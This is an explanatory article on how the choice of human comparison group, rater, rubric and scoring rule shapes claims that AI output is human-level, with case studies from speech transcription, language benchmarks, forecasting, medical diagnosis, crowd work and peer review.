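# Which humans? How the choice of comparison group shapes claims that AI output is human-level

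## What a claim of human-level quality says

Researchers and companies call the output of an AI system "human-level" when they judge its transcripts, summaries, translations or stories to be as good as those that people produce. Such a claim, also called a claim of human parity, means that the system does as well as a particular group of people, its comparison group. Studies differ in their comparison group and in their standard for doing as well, and either choice can determine whether a system is called human-level.

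In October 2016, for example, Microsoft made the disputed claim that its software transcribed telephone conversations as well as professional transcribers did. The measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in an official transcript. The revised version of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported error rates of 5.9% for the professionals and 5.8% for the software on Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers with an assigned topic. On CallHome, where friends and relatives chat freely, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

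Five months later IBM, a competitor, measured human error again on the same recordings. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reported human error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft's system was slightly worse than that on Switchboard and much worse on CallHome, though only the human error rates had changed since the first comparison.

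| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional transcribers, Microsoft's measurement | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best professional transcriber, IBM's measurement | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system would have beaten Microsoft's human figure on both sets of calls, but IBM (2017) announced that nobody had reached parity yet and that finding a standard measure of it was "more complex than it seems". On the Switchboard test, which has about 21,400 words, Microsoft's system beat its transcribers by about 20 words, and IBM corrected the human figure by about 170 words.

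The two companies had measured different things. Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without telling anyone they were a test. One person transcribed and a second corrected, as on any other job. IBM's contractor knew about the experiment, picked transcribers with a good record and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts. Three of them worked independently, a fourth checked their work, and IBM reported the result with the fewest errors. (After checking, the other two had error rates of 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard.) In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two members of the Microsoft team, granted that IBM had probed the limits of human accuracy more thoroughly. They added that one could go further, by using more transcribers or letting them confer, and asked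 "where to draw the line on human effort". Neither figure is a mistake. A customer who orders transcripts from a firm should expect something like Microsoft's figure, while IBM's is nearer to what careful people can manage.

In August 2017 Microsoft accepted 5.1% as the human error rate and reported a new system that matched it. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, later had a linguist correct the official transcripts and also changed some of the scoring rules. The error rate of IBM's newer research system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, while the best two of the four human transcripts they bought came to 4.3% and 4.8%. The system had some help, since it received the calls already cut into utterances and its training data included most of the speakers. Error rates still differ greatly between easy and hard recordings. Harrington,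 Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, cite rates for the leading system of about 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

### The parts of the claim

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning lacked an agreed framework for reporting human results in comparisons with models. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who study tests where people and machines answer questions about images, found in *HumanVQA* that most reports still omitted the procedure behind the human score. They argue that a human score cannot support a comparison with a model without that procedure. The most important parts of the procedure are the task and its test items, the comparison group, the conditions these people worked under, the raters, the rubric, and the rule for calling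 a draw.

The task is what the people and the machine both had to do, and the test items are the particular calls, articles or questions they did it on. Items for the same task can differ in difficulty. Microsoft's transcribers made almost twice as many errors on calls between relatives as on calls between strangers, so a single human error rate would have hidden that difference. How researchers pick the items also matters. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form for recording how people evaluated a language system, includes a question about whether the items were chosen at random or by hand.

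The comparison group is the set of people whose work or scores stand for "human". The claim that someone runs as fast as "a person" means little unless we know whether that person is a neighbour or the national champion. Many studies recruit crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no training in the subject. Others recruit experts, people with professional training or a proven record in the task, such as nurses for intensive-care reports or meteorologists for weather forecasts. Researchers then turn the group's results into one score, the human baseline, which may be the group's average, its majority answer or, as with IBM's 5.1%, its best attempt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part and to justify the baseline if it is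 neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model.

Conditions such as time, tools, instructions and what people can see or hear affect how well they perform. Microsoft gave its transcribers the same short clips from one side of a call that the machine got. This kept the voices separate but removed the context, which helps most with unfamiliar names and speaking styles. IBM's transcribers had the whole conversation, and Stolcke and Droppo suspect this is why they did so much better on CallHome than Microsoft's.

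Raters are the people, or now often the models, that score the outputs. They are a separate group from the people who produced the human versions, and their skill also matters, because an expert may mark down an output that a less skilled rater thinks is perfect. Raters too can be crowd workers or experts, and the choice between them was one of the points in dispute after a 2018 claim of human parity in translation.

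Raters also disagree with one another, and researchers check how much by having several of them score the same outputs. The plain percentage of matching scores can mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will match most of the time by luck. Inter-rater agreement is therefore usually a measure of how far raters match beyond what chance would produce. A common version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

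κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each approve 90 of 100 summaries and give the same verdict on 86. If they had approved summaries at random at that rate, they would have matched on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is then 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These two raters hardly share a standard despite matching on 86% of the summaries, and an average of their scores would be a poor measure of the summaries' quality.

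The rubric is the set of questions and the scale that raters use. Diners may rank two restaurants one way when asked "Did you enjoy the meal?" and the opposite way when asked "Was the fish fresh?" In the telephone tests, a computer program did the rating, and the rubric was the word error rate, which counts every error equally. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the effect with the sentence "I was at home". Transcripts that read "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error against the original's four words, so all three score 25%. Yet the missing "at" is harmless, while the added "not" could mislead a police investigation. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, made a similar point within days of Microsoft's announcement, while welcoming the result as a milestone.

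This kind of scoring needs a reference text, a human-written version that a program or rater compares with the machine's. Where the reference is wrong, correct output is counted as an error. References for conversation are especially unreliable because, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, the only record of what the speakers said is another human transcription. Part of the human "error" in 2016 and 2017 was therefore disagreement between careful listeners. The 2022 corrections to the reference lowered the error rate of IBM's research system by roughly 1.7 points, twice the gap between the two companies' human figures on Switchboard.

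Researchers often declare a draw between humans and machines when a statistical test finds no significant difference, meaning no gap larger than luck could easily produce. Stolcke and Droppo found none between Microsoft's machine and its transcribers on any of three tests. In 2021 Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, scored the same transcripts after tidying the text slightly differently. Two of the tests again showed a draw, and the third favoured the machine. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equality, because a study with fewer items is more likely to miss a real difference. A stricter rule is to decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, and then to test enough items to rule out a larger one.

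Ties raise a similar problem in pairwise comparisons, where a rater sees two outputs, such as a human summary and a machine summary, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, the machine wins 40, the human writer wins 35, and 25 are ties. The machine's win rate is 40% if ties count as failures to win, 53% if the researchers drop them, and 65% if they report how often it was "as good or better". The human writer scores 60% by that last rule, so either side could accurately be described as at least as good as the other in most comparisons.

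### Indistinguishable, equally liked, equally correct

Studies that get all six parts right can still support quite different conclusions, depending on what they measure. "As good as a human" may mean that readers cannot tell the two outputs apart, that readers like them equally, or that both are equally correct. People often substitute one of these claims for another, though each can be true without the others.

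Machine output is indistinguishable from human output if people guessing which is which do no better than chance. Stolcke and Droppo tested this informally at a speech technology conference in 2017. Visitors, most of whom knew the field, saw the official transcript of an utterance beside a human and a machine version, and guessed which version a person had typed. They were right in 188 of 353 tries, or 53%, which is within the range expected from chance. They could not hear the recordings. The result is decent evidence that human and machine mistakes look alike on the page, but it is no evidence of accuracy, because the test used only utterances with at least one transcription error. Outputs can also be easy to tell apart and equally accurate, like a printed bus timetable and a correct handwritten copy.

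How much readers like a text depends on what they want from it. Faria and colleagues note that human transcribers tend to leave out stammers and other words that carry little meaning. Someone reading the minutes of a meeting may well prefer a transcript without them. The word error rate counts most such omissions as errors, so readers can prefer the transcript with the worse score. A court that needs a witness's exact words, including hesitations, would prefer the verbatim transcript. Equal liking is the right test for a birthday poem but is nearly irrelevant to the dose on a medicine label.

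To judge correctness, a rater needs a source to check the output against, such as the recording for a transcript or the original article for a summary. A rater who sees only the summary can tell whether it reads smoothly but cannot spot an invented date. Similar error rates can also include different kinds of errors. Mansfield and colleagues counted 6.9% errors for the machine and 7.0% for the transcribers on Switchboard, but the transcribers more often missed a word and the machine more often substituted a wrong one. If either error affects a name in a police interview, a later search for that name will miss it, but only a substitution may point to someone else.

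## An average person, a majority vote or the best expert

On the Switchboard calls, IBM's machine made more errors than the best of the company's three transcribers and more than their average, but fewer than the worst. A machine can therefore do better than one human baseline and worse than another drawn from the same people.

### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose five people answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 80 right. The mean individual score is 80%. A researcher can also score their majority vote, which is whatever answer at least three of the five gave. If they err independently, so that one person's mistake on a question makes nobody else's more likely, the majority is right whenever exactly three, exactly four or all five people are right. The chance of that is:

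10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

An AI system that gets 90% right is ten percentage points better than the average person in this group and four points worse than the group's majority vote.

People's errors are seldom independent, because a confusing question tends to confuse most of them. Suppose ten of the 100 questions mislead all five people, but each person still gets 80 right. Each is then right on 80 of the other 90, or 88.9%. If their remaining errors are independent, the majority is right on 98.8% of those 90 questions and scores about 89 out of 100, which is below the system's 90%. If the five shared all their errors, voting would add nothing to the 80%. Voting can even lower accuracy. When each person has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, the majority of five independent voters is right 32% of the time.

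Another baseline is the best individual score. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of five points, that is about 86%. The lead grows with the size of the group, from 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two people to 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100, so a "best human" score is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part. Some of the winner's lead is also luck. If five equally skilled people, each with an 80% chance on every question, take a test of 50 questions, the top scorer will get about 86% on average. A researcher can remove this luck by picking the winner on one set of questions and using that person's score on another set as the baseline.

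A system's percentile is the share of the group that it beats, which depends on how much people's scores vary. If human scores average 80% with a standard deviation of five points, a system that scores 90% beats about 98% of the group. If the average is the same but the standard deviation is ten points, the same system beats 84%.

The right baseline depends on whom the machine would replace. Someone who would otherwise hire one ordinary worker should compare the machine with the average individual. A newspaper that has three editors vote on every headline should compare it with the majority vote, and include all three salaries when comparing costs.

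### Human scores on two language tests

After 2019, developers of language software competed on SuperGLUE, a set of ten English comprehension tasks with a public leaderboard that included a human score. In SQuAD, another popular test, the reader looks for the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. By 2023 the best systems had passed the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD, and people were talking of superhuman language understanding. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the human scores were obtained and found a mixture of methods.

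For the SuperGLUE task on word meanings, researchers averaged the scores of individual annotators, which ran from 79% to 82%, and got 80%. For at least eight of the other nine tasks, they used a majority vote, of four native speakers in one case and five paid workers in the rest. The leaderboard's "human" column therefore mixed the average scores of individuals with the scores of majority votes. The averaged task was one of the four on which people stayed ahead, by 80.0 to 77.7, and a vote would probably have widened that lead. The first version of SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the truth, which probably made people look worse than they were. The second version used a vote of about five answers per question.

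The people also answered far fewer questions than the systems. Six of the SuperGLUE human scores are based on 100 questions each, as little as 3% of the full test. The 3% was for a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, on which people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. With a sample of 100 questions, chance can easily move a score of 89% by six points in either direction, so the system's lead on this task is weak evidence that it outperforms people.

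Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on six others, and researchers did not always disclose it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores. This is plausible, but the effect of pay is hard to separate from the effect of selection, because the workers who earned $23.75 had also done at least as well as the median worker in a training round.

These tests have long been too easy for language models, but human baselines drawn from only a few people are still common. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1. Two annotators did each English task, and one annotator did each task in Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian. On judging the sentiment of Arabic texts, the human score was 95.0,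 against 77.5 for the best model. That human score came from one man with experience in language technology, who labelled fewer than 50 texts.

### Crowd workers, students and one excellent annotator

One study of pronouns is unusually helpful because it has enough participants to compute nearly every kind of human baseline. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 language model configurations whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, one particular person, or nobody in particular, as in "if a customer rings, tell them I'm out". Each person labelled 48 comments. Two linguists had labelled the comments separately and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83), and the answer key came from one of them.

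| Human baseline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mean of 41 crowd workers who reported skills in English language | 68.5% |
| Mean of 25 other crowd workers | 69.0% |
| Mean of 20 annotators selected for good performance | 78.5% |
| Mean of 7 local students with high marks in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and the 41 crowd workers | 86.2% |
| Best single annotator | 95.7% |

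The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5%, ahead of every baseline except the last, and outscored 72 of the 73 people. Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed with 93.6% and GPT-5 with 93.1%. The choice of baseline hardly matters for models this strong, but it would have mattered in late 2024, when a Claude model passed 80% on an earlier collection of such sentences and Hartmann thought it plausible that models had reached human level. If the sentences were equally hard, a model just above 80% would have beaten the crowd workers easily, tied with the students and lost to the majority vote.

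The crowd workers who claimed expertise scored 68.5%, no better than those who did not. Hartmann suspects that many of them misunderstood the recruitment platform's category "English language", which was meant to find linguists. A study that reported only this score could have called it an expert baseline in good faith. The students did 12 points better, although English was a second language for nearly all of them. But there were only seven students, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

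The annotators averaged about 70% correct. If their errors had been independent, a vote among around ten of them per comment should have been more than 90% correct, but the actual gain was much smaller. Hartmann found one error that many annotators shared. The instructions said to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but they followed the general definition of the categories and chose "nobody in particular". A vote cannot correct a mistake that so many voters share. The instructions were arguably wrong, and Hartmann has since revised them.

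The top annotator, one of the students, scored 95.7%. The best model scored 89.9% on the comments that this student labelled, so the student's lead was larger than the table suggests. But the student was the best of 73 people and labelled 48 comments, so without a second round we can't tell how much of the 95.7% was skill.

### Two meanings of "best"

Researchers also use "best human" for a score that no human achieved. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) had people and models mark the words in a sentence that express emotion, and measured the overlap with an answer key on a scale from 0 to 1. Three crowd workers marked each sentence, and their average score was 0.458. To get the "best" human score of 0.672, the researchers took whichever of the three attempts came closest to the key for each sentence. This requires knowing the answers, and it raises the score a great deal.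 Three independent people who are each right 80% of the time would score 99.2% under this rule.

When the model Qwen3-32B had to mark the emotional phrases inside the text, as the people did, it scored at most 0.579, well above the average worker and well below the composite. It appeared to match the demanding composite baseline, with 0.673, when it only had to list the phrases. On passages of five sentences, the average worker scored 0.297, the best model 0.410 and the composite 0.506.

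*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people design machine-learning experiments, an ability that matters for forecasts of AI progress. Its baseline for each of eight tasks was the best actual attempt by a human expert. The study recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and at least two attempted each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results in less than half the computing time, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

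Comparing a model with the best expert on each task is a harder test than comparing it with the average expert. With three experts per task, the best would score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean of such experts, while the model's score is the average of six runs per task, not its best run. But two or three people are a small sample of a profession, and a different set of experts could have changed the baseline considerably. A claim that Opus 5.5 beats the best researchers in the field would require a comparison with many more experts.

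### Predicting real events

Forecasting is well suited to comparing baselines because predictions can be checked against what happens, and large groups of people have known track records. As of December 2026, the best AI forecasting systems are more accurate than the median member of the public and roughly as accurate as groups of top forecasters, but some individual professionals still beat all of these systems.

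The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

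This rule also favours crowds. Say two people give 60% and 90% for an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average, but their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The average forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average. Researchers more often use the median forecast, which usually has the same advantage but is not guaranteed to. Matching a crowd is therefore normally harder than matching a typical member of it.

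In 2024 several research teams reported that language models had matched human crowds at forecasting or come close. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with forecasts collected that year from members of the public and from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But in its early rankings the public's median forecast came second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons. The superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081 (lower is better) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. So by then the best models were better than the public but still clearly worse than the superforecasters.

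Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, whose users form a third crowd. People and models could both see the current price or crowd forecast when they answered, so they could simply copy it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the organisers found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the numbers it had seen.

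In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated what copying the price would score on these questions. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 70.9, and three quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard did no better. The organisers' own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Much of the models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the human crowd behind the price. The superforecasters also saw the price but improved on it, scoring 75.6. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

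In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system was the first with a publicly named maker to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

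Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, had already objected to the human baseline in this comparison. The superforecasters answered once, in mid-2024, and the models now answer different questions, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. About eight superforecasters answered each question, under time pressure and without working in teams, whereas even a basic order from the company gets at least 16, who can update their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest here, but its objection is reasonable, because a bigger group that could discuss the questions would probably have scored better.

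The published scores are also confusing. In April the superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the drop to the index, which includes the average difficulty of all market questions so far. That average had risen, but this lowered every entry's score, so it cannot explain why Cassi's system moved ahead.

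Luck might explain an AI system's high score. AI developers enter many systems, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The best-of-k problem therefore applies to AI systems too. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that none, human or AI, demonstrably beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. Taken alone, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat it. Dominus considers it fair to take them alone because others had singled them out beforehand. That reason is not quite convincing for Cassi, since the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard. Its result in another competition is better evidence. On 20 August, Cassi's system was fourth in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting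 tournament open to people and AI systems, according to the leaderboard shown in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

**Professionals on the same questions.** The forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at about the same time. Its human team consists of ten professionals, or Pros, chosen for their records. They have three days per question and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, the bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so their luck in qualifying does not carry over. For yes-or-no questions a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

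score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means that the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0, which corresponds to giving an outcome a 65% chance when the Pros gave it 80%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, which corresponds to giving it 79% when the Pros gave it 80%. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may still have been slightly better, but the interval rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the summer season, again with no significant difference.

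In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot individually, even though the two teams were almost level. This may partly be because the bots had more to gain from pooling. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had already seen each other's forecasts and arguments, so their individual forecasts drew on some of the group's knowledge before any median was taken. Metaculus also warns that chance plays a larger role in a ranking of many individuals. By summer, only four of the ten Pros were ahead of every bot. Pooling all 274 bots did not help. That team scored −12.1 because most of the bots were much weaker than the top ten.

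In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. This is right if top human performance means the median of the 2024 superforecasters or a team of ten Pros, but too strong if it means the best individuals, because four Pros finished the summer ahead of every bot. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should replace the two-year-old baseline.

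These claims should specify which AI system was tested as carefully as which humans it was compared with. Cassi's system searches for news, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also entered simple bots that ran a news search and gave a general-purpose model a short standard prompt. The best of these came 18th out of 173. Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

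## The conditions under which the humans worked

Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters had to answer under time pressure could apply to many other comparisons. Qualified people can do badly if they are in a hurry, have little reason to try hard or lack their usual tools. Two well-known comparisons between AI and doctors have this weakness.

### Doctors on Reddit and doctors without a search engine

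The earlier study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), dates from the weeks after ChatGPT's release. It used 195 randomly chosen questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer questions from the public. A doctor had replied to each one in October 2022. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing which was which.

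The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. By their average ratings, 78.5% of its replies were good or very good, against 22.1% of the doctors', and 45.1% were at least "empathetic", against 4.6%. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) found many of the doctors' replies curt. One person who asked whether a change in bowel habits meant cancer was told, "This does not sound like cancer. I would advise stop googling." The advice may be sound, but few doctors would put it that way to their own patients.

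Longer replies from doctors did better. ChatGPT's share of the preferences fell to 71.4% when the doctor had written more than the median number of words, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter of doctors' replies. That quarter starts at about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average, so the study provides little evidence of how doctors would do at equal length. The doctors who wrote more may also have been more careful, so length may not be the whole cause.

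Ayers and colleagues used Reddit because privacy law kept them from giving a chatbot real patients' messages, and because removing the personal details could have changed the questions. They acknowledged that the evaluators were also co-authors and may have mistaken length for empathy, and that nobody checked the replies separately for accuracy. Their result is good evidence that health professionals liked ChatGPT's replies better than those of unpaid volunteers on a forum, but weak evidence about doctors who know the patient, have the medical records and answer as part of their job.

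The doctors in Microsoft's diagnosis study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), had a different handicap. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals only the findings that the doctor or system requests, and another model grades the diagnosis.

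Twenty-one doctors from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, got an average of 19.9% right on the 56 newest cases. The best of them got 41%. Microsoft's system, in which OpenAI's o3 model simulated a panel of five doctors, got about 80% on the full set in a low-cost version and 85.5% in its most accurate version. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap. The simulated panel does not explain it either, because o3 got 78.6% without it, though the tests it ordered cost much more.

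The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. All 21 were generalists, who in practice can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

The rules were meant to keep the doctors from finding the answers in the original cases, which are online, or getting hints from the AI-written summaries that some search engines now add. Nori and colleagues also wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves. They chose generalists because the cases come from many fields of medicine. They call the human score a "first-order approximation" and ask whether researchers should compare AI with one doctor or with a whole hospital team.

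Nobody tested the same doctors with their usual aids, so it is unclear how much of the 60-point gap those aids would have closed. A test that blocked the published cases but allowed textbooks and medical databases would have been more informative. The journal also picks unusually hard and instructive cases, so the 19.9% figure is not an estimate of how often doctors get a diagnosis right in practice.

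### Human answers that a machine wrote

The doctors had fewer tools than usual, but people in other studies may be using a language model without the researchers' knowledge. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work platform, to summarize research abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize machine text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a larger team with the same lead author estimated the share at around 30% on another summarization task.

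When some of the "human" answers secretly come from a model, people and machines look more alike than they are. Suppose people working alone would score 70 on some task and a model scores 90. If the model produced 40% of the "human" answers, the human baseline is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 78, and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12. If people would score 90 and the model 70, the baseline drops to 82 and the human lead also shrinks to 12. In both cases, a false finding of human parity becomes more likely.

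Newer estimates of how many online participants use language models vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each of two platforms. Signs such as pasted text suggested that under 10% of participants on Prolific, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, had used a language model for at least one written answer. The researchers could not confirm this.

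*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT weekly, with records of 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of these AI-assisted submissions.

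The lower figure is lower partly because it covers all sorts of studies, most of which give people little reason to ask a chatbot for help. Sehgal and colleagues consider it compatible with the higher estimates for selected tasks such as summarizing scientific texts. It also counts only ChatGPT use, though three quarters of the workers who shared their histories used another AI service more than once a month. Researchers collecting human summaries to compare with a model's should therefore not assume a rate as low as 1%, especially on Mechanical Turk.

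Researchers sometimes keep machine answers that they notice. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing some written by a language model, and about six of the 44 kept them without any special treatment. Experts use language models too. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in which a detector classified about 21% of the peer reviews as fully AI-generated. A study that used those reviews as its human baseline would partly be comparing AI output with other AI output.

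In the second 2023 study, asking crowd workers not to use language models, or disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut estimated use by about half. But the workers who were asked not to use them also wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. A ban can therefore lower the human baseline even as it reduces the amount of AI-assisted work in it. People working without AI and people using their normal tools are both reasonable comparison groups, as long as the researchers know which one they have.

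### Well-paid peer reviewers

Academic journals usually rely on unpaid experts to review papers, so a comparison of AI reviews with ordinary human ones invites the objection that the humans were overworked. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) tried to avoid this objection by using 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard-based service that gives academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal.

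Specialists in the field choose the reviewers from other universities. The service pays them well and tells them that good work will probably bring another assignment. They read the whole paper without seeing the author's name and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high, and several former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. The reviews date from 2019 to 2026. Many predate ChatGPT, and the style did not change over time, so hidden AI use is less of a concern.

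Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the paper and the human reviewers' instructions but no tools. The human reviewers had a small advantage because they could also consult supplementary files. In the "tuned" condition, Claude received instructions the researchers had written for an AI reviewer, and it searched the web about 12 times per review. The matched condition tests whether Claude or the humans do the same job better with nearly the same material, while the tuned condition is closer to what a journal could get if it set up the system with some care.

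The main judge was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders and counted a review as the winner only if it chose that review both times. Claude won 132 of the 134 pairs, the human reviewers won none, and two were undecided. Claude also ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in each of the seven areas the judge assessed, such as methods and communication. AI models can favor text by other AI models, so this result needs support from other evidence.

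Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs of reviews, and they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. According to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), they did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI model. With so few judgments, the true preference rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The editors had also not read the papers, so they could hardly judge whether the criticisms were correct.

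King and Worthington therefore checked the reviews' claims against the papers. In the matched condition, 57 of 1,039 checks of Claude's claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%), according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). A claim counted as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it, so the checks could have missed mistakes about other research in both sets of reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI judge still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 pairs when the judge had the full paper. Claude stayed ahead when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length and when they had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style.

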